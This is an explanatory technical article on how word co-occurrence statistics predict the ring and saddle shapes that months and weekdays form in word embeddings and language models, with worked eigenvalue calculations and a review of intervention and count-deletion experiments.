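# Testing whether text statistics predict which concepts form rings, curves and periodic features in language models

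## How word counts predict a shape

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The network represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an embedding, which can be treated as the position of a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the weekdays and the months lie on rings, both in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and in Meta's later Llama. Historical years lie along a single rippling curve. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that a linear probe (a simple regression trained to predict a property from the embeddings) recovers the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. The models learned this structure from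 text alone, with no calendar or map built in.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proposed that the shapes in all three findings follow from how often words appear near one another in ordinary prose. They derived the ring of months from the way two months appear together less often the further apart they are in the year. The idea is unusually easy to test because counting words requires no neural network, so one can predict the shape before looking at the trained model.

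### From a count to a position

Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appear near each other in English Wikipedia as of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning, keeping only the 25,000 most common words. They used a sliding window that reached 16 places either side of each word, and weighted each neighbour by distance, from 16 for an adjacent word down to 1 for a word 16 places away. Dividing a pair's weighted count by the total for all pairs gives Pij, the co-occurrence of words i and j. Summing Pij over every word j gives Pi, which measures how common word i is.

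Raw co-occurrence mostly shows which words are common. If words fell into the text independently of one another, Pij would equal Pi times Pj, so the informative quantity is the departure from that product. The normalized co-occurrence matrix, written M*, records it for every pair:

M*(ij) = (Pij − PiPj) / ½(Pij + PiPj)

The numerator of M* is the observed value minus the value expected if the two words were independent, and the denominator is the average of the observed and expected values. If two words appear together 1.5 times as often as expected, the numerator is 0.5 times the expected value, the denominator is 1.25 times the expected value, and M* is 0.4. M* is 1 for words that appear together three times as often as expected, 0 for independent words, and −2, the minimum, for words that never appear together.

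Linguists have long used a similar measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of Pij / PiPj. For a pair of words that occurs together 1.5 times as often as expected, PMI is 0.405 and M* is 0.4, and the two stay close as long as the departure from independence is moderate. The important difference is in pairs that almost never occur together, where PMI falls toward minus infinity but M* never goes below −2.

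Next come the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, with a special property: multiplying the list by the table gives back the same list, stretched or shrunk by a constant factor. That factor is the eigenvalue. A symmetric table like M* is exactly a sum of patterns, one per eigenvector, each weighted by its eigenvalue, so the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues account for most of what is in the table. The embedding of word i then has as its μ-th coordinate

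W(iμ) = Φ(iμ) × √|λμ|

where Φ(iμ) is the entry for word i in the μ-th eigenvector and λμ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The square root is there because one measures the similarity of two words by multiplying their embeddings together, coordinate by coordinate, and summing. Each product contains the root twice, which puts the full eigenvalue back. Apart from the sign, which the formula drops, the similarities between embeddings then rebuild the table of counts.

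### Why training ends at this formula

The formula describes a family of simple models, of which word2vec (Mikolov et al., 2013) is the best known. Word2vec goes through a text and, for each pair of words that occur within the same window, adjusts their vectors to raise their dot product. It also lowers the dot product of word pairs drawn at random.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where the two pushes balance. Let x be the product of the two vectors and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The upward push is proportional to the number of real sightings of the pair times σ(−x), and the downward push to the expected number of random sightings times σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, the pushes cancel when e^x equals the ratio of real to random sightings. Taking logarithms gives

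x = PMI − log k

with k the number of random pairs the program draws for each real one. So word2vec, whose designers never mentioned PMI in its objective, is building a PMI table.

Training can build the table exactly only if the vectors are long enough, and they never are. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and each vector has a few hundred entries, so training can only produce a compressed version of the table. Levy and Goldberg saw that this version gives common pairs more weight than rare ones. They also found that splitting the eigenvalues by square root worked best in practice, but they had no theoretical reason for it. Which compressed version training reaches remained an open question for about a decade.

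Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this question for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced word2vec's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, with its fourth-order expansion around the point where all vectors are zero, which is near where training begins. They also chose the weights so that every pair of words counts equally. Completing the square then turns the loss, up to constants, into the sum of squared differences between M* and the table of embedding products. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best fit in d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, provided those eigenvalues are positive. The model learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first, each along its own S-shaped curve, so stopping early has much the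 same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions.

Word2vec and the simplified model were both trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and vectors of 200 entries. On a standard set of analogy puzzles (man is to woman as king is to what?), word2vec solved 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Taking the eigenvectors of M* directly, without training, gave 66.3%. The same operation on the PMI table gave 8.4%, because the huge negative entries of pairs that almost never meet dominate the fit. Setting all the negative entries to zero raised the score only to 50.6%. The formula therefore has good support for word2vec, including from a test it could easily have failed.

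If each word has one vector, training cannot learn an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue. Word2vec normally gives each word two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. Under a suitable starting condition, training then keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, which is why the formula contains an absolute value. On Wikipedia, roughly half the eigenvalues of M* are negative. Karkada and colleagues blame this for an error in their 2026 predictions, which tend to get the relative sizes of the components right but the overall scale wrong.

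The bigger gap is between word2vec and a modern language model. Models such as Llama and Google's Gemma take word order into account, work over long contexts and learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). No theorem extends the formula to these models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same style of analysis to next-token prediction and traces concepts to principal components, the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. But it builds on exact solutions for training that require a squared-error loss, and language models are ordinarily trained with a different one. Karkada and colleagues rely instead on earlier experiments by Cagnetta, Wyart and others, in which language models learn the statistics of pairs before those of longer combinations. These experiments make it plausible that pair counts have a lasting effect on a large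 model, but this has to be tested for each concept.

### Why a cycle gives waves

The eigenvectors of M* usually have to be computed numerically and follow no formula, but for some groups of words there is a shortcut. Suppose the value of M* for two months depends only on how many months separate them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. This property is called translation symmetry, and the kernel C(a) gives the value for each separation a. In the table for the twelve months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

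Take n words on such a cycle, number them from 0 to n − 1, and try as an eigenvector a cosine wave that goes round m times, with the value cos(2πmx/n) at word x. Multiplying by the table gives, at word x, the sum over all separations a of C(a) cos(2πm(x + a)/n). The school formula for the cosine of a sum splits this into two parts:

cos(2πmx/n) × Σ C(a) cos(2πma/n) − sin(2πmx/n) × Σ C(a) sin(2πma/n)

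The second sum is zero, because a steps forward and a steps back have the same kernel value and opposite sines. What is left is the wave one started with, times a number that is the same for every word. So the wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is

λ(m) = Σ C(a) cos(2πma/n)

The same calculation works for the sine wave and gives the same eigenvalue. Mathematicians call such waves Fourier modes and describe each by its period, the number of steps after which it repeats. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) reached the same result using group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and extended it to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

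The argument only requires the kernel to be the same in both directions, so every such kernel on a cycle produces the same set of waves. The kernel's form determines how large each wave is, through the eigenvalue λ(m). A sine and a cosine of the same period have equal eigenvalues, so together they place each word at an angle on a circle. For months, the kernel falls off steadily with distance, and an exponential curve fits it well. When a kernel falls off steadily, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, and a plot of the first two principal components shows the words going once around a ring. Waves with shorter periods have smaller amplitudes and bend the ring out of its plane.

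### Four seasons by hand

Four words are enough to illustrate this. In an invented example, the kernel for spring, summer, autumn and winter is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. These values correspond to pairs that occur together 3, 1.5 and about 1.1 times as often as they would if the words were independent. Spring's row in the table is 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4. For each wave that is nonzero at spring, multiplying this row by the wave entry by entry and adding the products gives the eigenvalue, because the wave's value at spring is 1.

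| Wave | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Cosine, period 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Sine, period 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 (from summer's row) |
| Alternating, period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The constant wave has the largest eigenvalue, but it is the same for every season, so subtracting the average embedding before computing principal components removes it. Each of the other waves, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of each season's position. Spring is at (0.67, 0, 0.27), summer at (0, 0.67, −0.27), autumn at (−0.67, 0, 0.27) and winter at (0, −0.67, −0.27).

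Seen from above, the four points are evenly spaced around a circle in the right order. From the side, spring and autumn sit a little above the plane and summer and winter a little below, which gives the ring a saddle shape. The months form the same shape with more points, and researchers call it a Pringle. In the seasons example, the flat ring accounts for 1.8 of the remaining 2.1 units of eigenvalue, about 86% of the variance, and the vertical direction accounts for the rest.

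If the value for opposite seasons rises from 0.1 to 0.4, all pairs of seasons are equally close. The three remaining eigenvalues all become 0.6, so the four points form a regular tetrahedron and no pair of directions stands out as a ring. The table still has its cyclic symmetry and its eigenvectors are still waves, but a visible ring also requires the values to fall with distance, and they no longer do.

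### What the experimenter supplies

The theory predicts how a given group of words is arranged, but someone has to choose the group. It does not identify which words form a concept or which groups are worth analysing. The full table covers a whole vocabulary, and its leading eigenvectors relate to broad topics. In the 2025 experiments of Karkada and colleagues, the first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography. The ring of months appears when one analyses the twelve month words alone.

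The order of the words is also an outside input, as is the choice to treat them as a cycle rather than a line with two ends. Diagonalizing the counts numerically requires neither input, and the order emerges from the result. The sine and cosine formulas can't be used until every word has been given a position.

For the kernel for months and years, Karkada and colleagues assumed an exponential curve and estimated from the counts how quickly it falls. The comparison is still fair because they fitted the curve to the counts, not to the embeddings they meant to predict. They also made some smaller choices. They left May out when computing the axes for the word embeddings, because "may" is also a verb. For Gemma, they had to choose a sentence to put the month in ("The month of the year is January") and a layer of the network to read from. All of these choices are defensible, but they contribute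 to a close match, and how much they contribute should be checked in each case.

### Four grades of evidence

The most common evidence is a visual comparison of the predicted shape with the model's embeddings. This is weak support because any kernel on a cycle that falls steadily with distance yields a ring, so a ring in the plot cannot show that the counts from this text, with this kernel, are responsible for it. Two shapes can also look alike in a plot but differ in detail. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges even the description of weekdays as a ring, one of the best-known examples, for Llama-3.1-8B.

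A numerical match is better, provided it comes with a baseline. Storan and colleagues computed embeddings for the months from a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and compared each month's position on the first four principal components with the position their theory predicts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.96. When they shuffled the month labels at random, it averaged 0.35. The shuffled score is well above zero because the comparison rotates the predicted circles into the best alignment, and with only twelve points even a wrong order can be made to fit somewhat. The baseline shows how much similarity this fitting produces by itself. However, the embeddings came from a simple word-embedding model, so the high score tests the formula only where its derivation already applies.

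Even an excellent numerical match does not show that pair counts cause the shape. The calendar affects how people write about months in many other ways, and a large model could get its ring from another regularity with the same symmetry. Researchers can test this by changing the text, training a new model on it and checking whether the shape changes as the new counts predict. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and the results need careful interpretation because an edit meant to remove one statistic often disturbs others.

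A model can have a ring without being able to use it for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues tested models on simple calendar questions, such as what day comes two days after Monday, with 49 prompts for weekdays and 144 for months. GPT-2 has the rings, but its accuracy on them was trivial. This is what one would expect if the rings came from word counts and not from a need to calculate.

A correlation between shape and skill does not show that a model uses the shape either. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well linear probes recover days, months and years with how well models answer questions about dates, and found the link generally strongest for years. It interprets the weaker results for months and days as a sign that models represent them less robustly. Some of that weakness might instead come from a ring, which puts December next to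 January, while a linear probe has to place them at opposite ends of a line from 1 to 12. Showing that a model uses the ring requires an intervention. Researchers would have to move the model's internal state for "Monday" round the ring to the position of "Wednesday", change nothing else, and check whether the answer to "two days from Monday" changes from Wednesday to Friday.

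## Months of the year: a predicted ring

Months are the easiest concept for testing the link between counts and shape. They are evenly spaced, they form a cycle, and each has its own common word, although the second meaning of "May" causes trouble. Karkada and colleagues made months the leading example of their theory. Storan and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller body of text before moving on to musical chords and stars. Language models can also answer questions about months, so researchers can check whether a model uses its ring.

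### How month counts fall with distance

Karkada and colleagues extracted the rows and columns for the twelve months from their M* table for Wikipedia. Pairs of months with the same separation have nearly the same value, as translation symmetry requires. An exponential curve fits the average values at every separation except zero, where a month is paired with itself.

In an exponential curve, each extra month of separation multiplies the value by the same factor. The calendar adds a complication, since an article that mentions April and January may mean the January before that April, the one after it, or one from another year. The kernel therefore adds up an exponential for every copy of the month:

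C(x) = e^(−|x|/s) + e^(−|x − 2|/s) + e^(−|x + 2|/s) + …

Here x is the distance between two months on a scale where a year has length 2, so one month is 1/6. The number s sets how slowly the curve falls. Karkada and colleagues call this function a periodized exponential kernel. If s is 1, each exponential shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 over six months. The kernel is then 1.31 for a month with itself, 1.16 for neighbouring months, 0.96 for months three apart and 0.85 for months six apart.

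### From the kernel to the ring

With this kernel, the sum that gives the eigenvalue of a wave going m times round the year has an exact answer. Because the kernel already contains every copy of each month, summing it over twelve months is the same as summing one plain exponential over an endless row of months. A month r steps away contributes q^r × cos(30° × mr), where q = e^(−1/(6s)) is the factor by which the exponential shrinks each month. These contributions form a geometric series, which adds up to

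(1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30° × m) + q²)

Karkada and colleagues multiply this by 2/12, so that the result approaches a limit as the number of words on the cycle grows. The limit is

a² = 2s / (1 + s²k²), with k = πm

where a is the amplitude of the wave and a² is proportional to the variance it carries. The table gives both versions for s = 1. Its last column combines the sine and cosine of each period and leaves out the constant wave.

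| Times round the year (m) | Period in months | a², very many words | a², twelve months | Share of variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.184 | 0.189 | 61% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 17% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 9% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 5% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 2% |

The twelve-month wave has more than three times the variance of the six-month wave, which is the next largest. Its sine and cosine are therefore the first two principal components, and the months appear as a ring. The third component comes from the six-month wave, which bends the ring into a saddle, or Pringle, shape. That wave's amplitude is a little over half that of the ring, so the bend is easy to see in a three-dimensional plot.

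The formula also limits how flat the ring can be. The twelve-month wave has at most about 3.7 times the variance of the six-month wave, however slowly the exponential falls, and the ratio drops towards 1 as s shrinks. A single-cosine kernel would give a perfectly flat ring, because every other eigenvalue would be zero. The saddle is therefore more informative than the ring, since it shows that the kernel is not a plain cosine.

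### Word embeddings and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curve with two sets of embeddings. They computed the first from the full 25,000-word table with the eigenvector formula and took the second from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. For the second set, they put each month at the end of the same short sentence and recorded the model's internal state (2,304 numbers) at the last token after each of the 26 layers. Each month is a single token for Gemma, so splitting words into pieces doesn't affect the comparison.

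Karkada and colleagues show the comparison as a plot on the leading principal components and as a Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between every pair of month embeddings. The Gram matrix is the stricter test because it uses every dimension. Rotating the embeddings also doesn't change it, so they don't need to be aligned first. The researchers call the agreement excellent but judge it by eye.

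They also ran a finer test, treating each date, such as "January 1", as a single word and computing embeddings for all 365. Plotting one principal component against another then gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by plotting one sine wave against another. The number of loops depends on the ratio of the two periods, and the proportions depend on the amplitudes, so an error in the predicted periods or amplitudes would be visible. The curves had the predicted form. A match across 365 points is much less likely to be luck than a match across twelve, though this test also used word embeddings and not a large model.

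Karkada and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia, but Google has not published the text it trained Gemma on. Applying the prediction to Gemma therefore also assumes that, in its training text, months appear together less often the further apart they are in the year, much as they do in Wikipedia. This assumption is safe for the ring itself, because any steady fall produces one. But the relative size of the six-month wave depends on s, which could well differ between encyclopedia articles, news reports and online discussions. A sharper test would count words in several kinds of text with different values of s and see which best predicts the depth of Gemma's saddle.

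### Where the prediction misses

The exponential curve does not fit the diagonal of the table, where each month is paired with itself, probably because a passage that mentions January once tends to mention it again for reasons unrelated to the calendar. Karkada and colleagues argue that the error is harmless because, if every diagonal entry is off by the same amount, every eigenvalue shifts by that amount and the waves stay in the same order.

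Under their argument, an error on the diagonal can change the proportions of the waves without changing their order. In the example with s = 1, the eigenvalues before the factor of 2/12 are 1.13 for the twelve-month wave and 0.33 for the six-month wave, a ratio of about 3.5. If the diagonal were 0.2 higher than the curve, they would be 1.33 and 0.53, and the ratio would fall to 2.5. The ring would look the same from above, but the saddle would be deeper. Karkada and colleagues report that the relative amplitudes they predict appear to be correct, so the diagonal error in the full Wikipedia counts cannot be large compared with the leading eigenvalues.

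The absolute scale is wrong because the embeddings reproduce |M*|, which is M* with its negative eigenvalues made positive. Karkada and colleagues split M* into its positive and negative parts and found that the months have translation symmetry in each part, so the eigenvectors are still waves and only their amplitudes change.

Fitting the kernel to |M*| would have removed the error. However, computing |M*| requires the eigenvectors of the entire 25,000-word table, while M* for the months requires only the counts for twelve words. The correction would lose much of the theory's appeal, which is that one can predict the shape from a few counts.

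"May" poses a different problem because it is also a verb. In the 17-million-word sample that Storan and colleagues used, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month, and most of these uses are the verb. Suppose the month occurs near "January" three times as often as chance, which gives an M* of 1, and the verb occurs near "January" exactly as often as chance. If only 16% of uses are the month, "may" overall occurs near "January" about 1.3 times as often as chance, and M* drops to roughly 0.3. The verb weakens May's measured association with every other month in the same way.

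Karkada and colleagues left "may" out when computing the axes, which keeps it from tilting them for the other eleven months. Storan and colleagues instead tried to separate the month from the verb. They kept "may" only where it had a digit directly before it, two digits directly after it, or another month next to it. This left 3,129 uses, similar to the counts for other months, and raised the average cosine similarity between predicted and measured positions from 0.90 to 0.96.

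Gemma can separate the meanings of "May", but only with help from the prompt. When Karkada and colleagues gave it the bare word, May stayed off the circle through all the layers. When they put "The month of the year is" in front, the distortion faded over the layers. The counting theory can't describe this correction because it gives each word one fixed vector. The prompt also names the category, so Gemma's clean ring appears for words that the prompt has already identified as months.

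### A retest on 17 million words

Storan and colleagues used text8, the first 100 million bytes of a cleaned copy of English Wikipedia. It has about 1/160 as much text as Karkada and colleagues counted, and each month appears in it only 2,771 to 3,650 times. Storan and colleagues kept the same window and weights.

They averaged M* over all pairs of months with the same separation, without assuming an exponential curve. This reduces the 78 distinct entries of the month table to seven numbers, one for each separation from 0 to 6 months, which account for 87% of the variation in the table (R² = 0.87). In a table of random numbers, seven such averages would account for about 8%. So the symmetry is a good approximation, and the remaining 13% comes from particular pairs of months that depart from it.

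If the symmetry were exact, the sine and cosine of each period would have equal eigenvalues. The measured eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59 for the twelve-month pair, which makes the ring an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the six-month pair. The median step from one month to the next on the ring is 31°, where even spacing would give 30°. On the circle formed by the six-month waves, the median step is 66°, where even spacing would give 60°. The twelve steps go round this circle twice, so they must average 60°, and a median of 66° implies that some consecutive months are too close together. On average, the twelve-month pair has about 2.3 times the variance of the six-month pair, which is within the range that an exponential kernel allows.

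The predicted and measured coordinates of the months have a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels are shuffled. Of 500 shuffles, 95% scored below 0.53. The score of 0.96 depends on first rotating or reflecting each of the two predicted circles to fit the measurements, because the theory predicts the order and spacing of the months but not where January sits on the circle. This fitting helps the prediction only a little, because there are 48 measured coordinates to match. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the score cannot detect an error in the overall scale.

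The more serious limitation is that this comparison doesn't use a trained model. The "embeddings" are eigenvectors of the same twelve-by-twelve table that supplied the seven averages. The score of 0.96 therefore measures how much of the table's geometry remains after replacing each entry with the average for its separation. This is good evidence that real text is symmetric enough to produce a ring, even in a small sample, but it adds nothing to the evidence from Gemma.

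Both corpora also come from Wikipedia. In any case, the month table cannot be the whole explanation, because the ring remains when every month pair is deleted from the counts.

### Weekdays and the gaps between them

Weekdays provide a test in more models. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, which come from different developers and all read each weekday as a single token. They averaged each model's internal state for each day over a set of sentences and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. For every curve, the shortest route through the seven points visited the days in calendar order, so the circular arrangement appears in all three models.

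Gupta and colleagues dispute whether the curve between the points means anything. They moved Llama's internal state along the curve at a constant speed at layer 2, early in the network, and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was small near each weekday and large between weekdays, so the output changed in seven steps. The change was much smoother when they moved the state at layer 28, close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues had also found smooth change in an earlier experiment that intervened late in the network. Some of the step pattern comes from the output vocabulary, which has only seven day names. The pattern shrank but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday words from the output.

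Engels and colleagues suggested that the positions between days might stand for the time of day, because "early" and "late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours. The new experiments reproduced the shift but found it small. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the days by similar amounts. Moving the state halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

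None of this contradicts the counting theory, which gives positions only for words. For weekdays, it predicts only seven separate points in a circle. Months differ because there are words for the dates in between, and in the word embeddings those dates fill in the loop.

The weekday experiments also help address the month test's reliance on a single prompt. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and substituted the other six days into each. The text before the day mostly moved all seven days together and left their arrangement intact. Removing this shared movement reduced the scatter in each day's position from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. If months behave the same way, the choice of sentence should matter little after subtracting the average embedding.

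### Whether models calculate with the ring

A ring is convenient for calendar arithmetic because adding two months is the same as turning by 60°. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found that changing the position on the circle can change the answers Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B give to calendar questions. The circle they studied appears at the token for the starting day or month, in many layers but not all.

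In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. When the offset was no longer than one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. Most of the errors came when the answer ran past the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. This is odd if the model finds the answer by rotating around a ring, because on a ring the step from December to February is no harder than the step from March to May.

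To find where the model does the calculation, Feucht and colleagues ran it on pairs of questions and copied part of its internal state from one run to the other, along directions selected by a training procedure. If the copied part holds the starting month, then copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October. At the last token, just before the final stage of layer 18, copying the starting month worked in more than 95% of cases. Just after that stage, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer could be copied instead. Layer 18 is therefore where the model combines the month with the offset.

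Feucht and colleagues could not reliably detect a month ring on the last token at that point. They found a ring on the starting month's token across the layers, but on the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

They then copied the state at layer 18 from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. With the state from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 + 8, because August is the eighth month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. A ring with twelve positions would represent 3 and 15 identically, so the model must be representing the plain sum. It gave the predicted sum, or a number exactly 100 higher, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. When they copied the state from 6 + 8 into a month question, the model answered February about as often as it normally answers month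 questions correctly.

The model often adds correctly even when it gets a month question wrong. For questions such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the right sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. The error then comes from converting the sum into a month.

Karkada and colleagues cite both sets of experiments as evidence that models use wave-like representations to add. Feucht and colleagues find such waves at layer 18, but the periods include 2, 5 and 10, which match decimal numbers, and not 12 or 7, which would match months and weekdays. They changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours using directions learned from plain addition, but had to amplify the waves tenfold. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and the same neurons matter for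 the calendar tasks.

The two accounts are compatible if the ring records which month the question starts from. Moving "August" round the ring to "October" would then change the answer whether the model next rotates a circle or computes 6 + 10, so an intervention at the starting token cannot distinguish the two methods. The copying experiments at the last token can, and their results favour ordinary addition.

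That conclusion holds for one model, and others may work differently. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 86% for Llama, 59% for Mistral and 77% for Qwen on 49 weekday questions, with only the names of days allowed as answers. Mistral may be using the same method as Llama badly, or a different method. Feucht and colleagues also tested only forward steps. A ring might be more useful for questions they did not ask, such as which month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September. They also did not analyse how Llama converts 14 into February. The ring reappears at the last token in the layers after the addition, so Llama could be using it for that conversion.

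## Months again, with every month pair deleted from the counts

The prediction of the month ring uses only counts of how often the twelve month names co-occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues deleted those counts, recomputed the word embeddings and still found a ring with the months in the right order.

### The deletion

They set the co-occurrence Pij of every pair of months, including each month with itself, to PiPj, the value for independent words. This makes M* zero in all 144 cells of the month table and leaves every other count unchanged. The full table for their 25,000-word vocabulary has 625 million cells, so the edit changes about one cell in 4.3 million. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited table, again leaving May out when they computed the principal components.

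With every month pair deleted from the counts, the months still formed a circle in calendar order. The dot products between their embeddings came very close to the original values that the researchers had erased.

With only 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings cannot reproduce the edited table exactly. Matching the 144 zeros barely improves the fit to all 625 million numbers, so the best fit instead fills those cells with values that follow the pattern in the rest of the table. Film recommendation systems use the same effect to estimate a viewer's missing rating from other viewers' ratings.

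### How other words supply the calendar

The remaining counts can only imply the right values for the deleted pairs if they contain information about the calendar. Karkada and colleagues argue that they do, because many words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". December and January therefore have similar counts with thousands of other words, even if the two names never appear together.

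Their model of this effect has one hidden quantity, the time of year t, which runs from −T/2 to T/2, where T is the length of the year. Each word i has a seasonal centre ti, and its probability at time t is

P(i|t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − ti))

Here P(i) is the word's overall probability and g describes how the season raises or lowers it. The function g is symmetric, peaks at zero, falls steadily towards the opposite season and averages zero over the year.

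To get from single words to pairs, the model assumes that two words occur independently once the time of year is fixed. The co-occurrence is then the average of P(i|t) P(j|t) over the year. Multiplying out the brackets gives

P(i,j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + avg g(t − ti) + avg g(t − tj) + avg g(t − ti) g(t − tj)]

The second and third terms in the square brackets are zero, because g averages zero. In the last term, measuring time from the centre of word i turns the average into one of g(u) g(u + Δ), where Δ = ti − tj. The two centres now enter only through their difference. Writing K(Δ) for this average,

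P(i,j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + K(Δ)] and PMI = log(1 + K(Δ))

So the model produces the translation symmetry that the earlier derivation had to assume. It does so for all seasonal words, including the twelve months.

For example, if g(t) = 0.8 cos(2πt/T), a word's frequency is 1.8 times its average at its peak and 0.2 times its average half a year later. K(Δ) is then 0.32 cos(2πΔ/T), so two words with the same peak occur together 1.32 times as often as chance, and two words with peaks half a year apart 0.68 times as often. Their M* values are about 0.28 and −0.38.

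### Why 144 zeros change so little

Suppose N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year. Their table is cyclic, so its eigenvectors are waves. Each eigenvalue is a sum over all N words and therefore grows in proportion to N. In the example, the sine and cosine with a one-year period each have an eigenvalue of about 0.16N, or 160 for a thousand words. The logarithm in the PMI formula makes the eigenvalue of the six-month wave negative, with about a twelfth of that magnitude. Karkada and colleagues suggest this as one way seasonal words could produce negative eigenvalues.

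The effect of the deletion does not grow with N. Every entry of M* lies between −2 and 2, so the square root of the sum of the squares of the 144 erased entries is at most √(144 × 4) = 24. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can move by more than 24. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, how far an eigenvector can turn depends on the size of the change divided by the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalues. For a thousand seasonal words that ratio is at most about 24/160, or 15%, and for ten thousand it is about 1.5%.

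These bounds apply to an eigenvector as a whole, while the damage falls on the twelve rows that matter for the test. In a simplified case one can work out the effect on those rows exactly. Let the kernel be a single cosine of height c, and let the table contain the twelve months and H other seasonal words, spread evenly over the year. For each of the two waves the problem shrinks to a table with two rows, one for the months and one for the helper words:

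| | Months | Helper words |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 0 (6c before the deletion) | c√(3H) |
| Helper words | c√(3H) | cH/2 |

Keeping only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue restores the month values to a fraction

√(H / (H + 48))

of their original size. Ten helper words restore 42%, a hundred restore 82% and a thousand restore 98%. The height c cancels out, so weak seasonality would do as well as strong if the counts contained no noise. The sine and cosine shrink equally, which makes the ring smaller but keeps its order.

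Real words differ in much more than their season, so Karkada and colleagues extended the model by giving each word a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as plural or royal, alongside its seasonal centre. If season and attributes affect the counts independently, the PMI is a sum of one seasonal term and one term for each attribute. Some eigenvectors are then pure seasonal waves, and others mark a single attribute. With d attributes there are 2^d words at every point of the year, and the seasonal eigenvalues are 2^d times as large. The independence is an idealization, but the extension shows that the ring can form in a vocabulary with other structure.

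### Ten seasonal words and seventeen numbers

Karkada and colleagues tested the role of the other words directly by computing embeddings from a table of 22 words: the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words. The month pairs were still zero and now made up 144 of the 484 cells, or 30%. The months nevertheless formed a ring in the correct order, this time including May.

As a control, they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen". Their co-occurrence counts with the months show no seasonal pattern, and the months were not in order in the resulting embeddings. There were more number words than seasonal words, so the failure cannot be due to having too few helper words.

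To find seasonal words, they measured how strongly each word's embedding lines up with each month's. The twelve results are like arrows on a clock face, each pointing towards its month, with a length set by the strength of the match. The sum of the arrows is long if the word belongs to one part of the year and short if it doesn't, and its direction gives the word's season.

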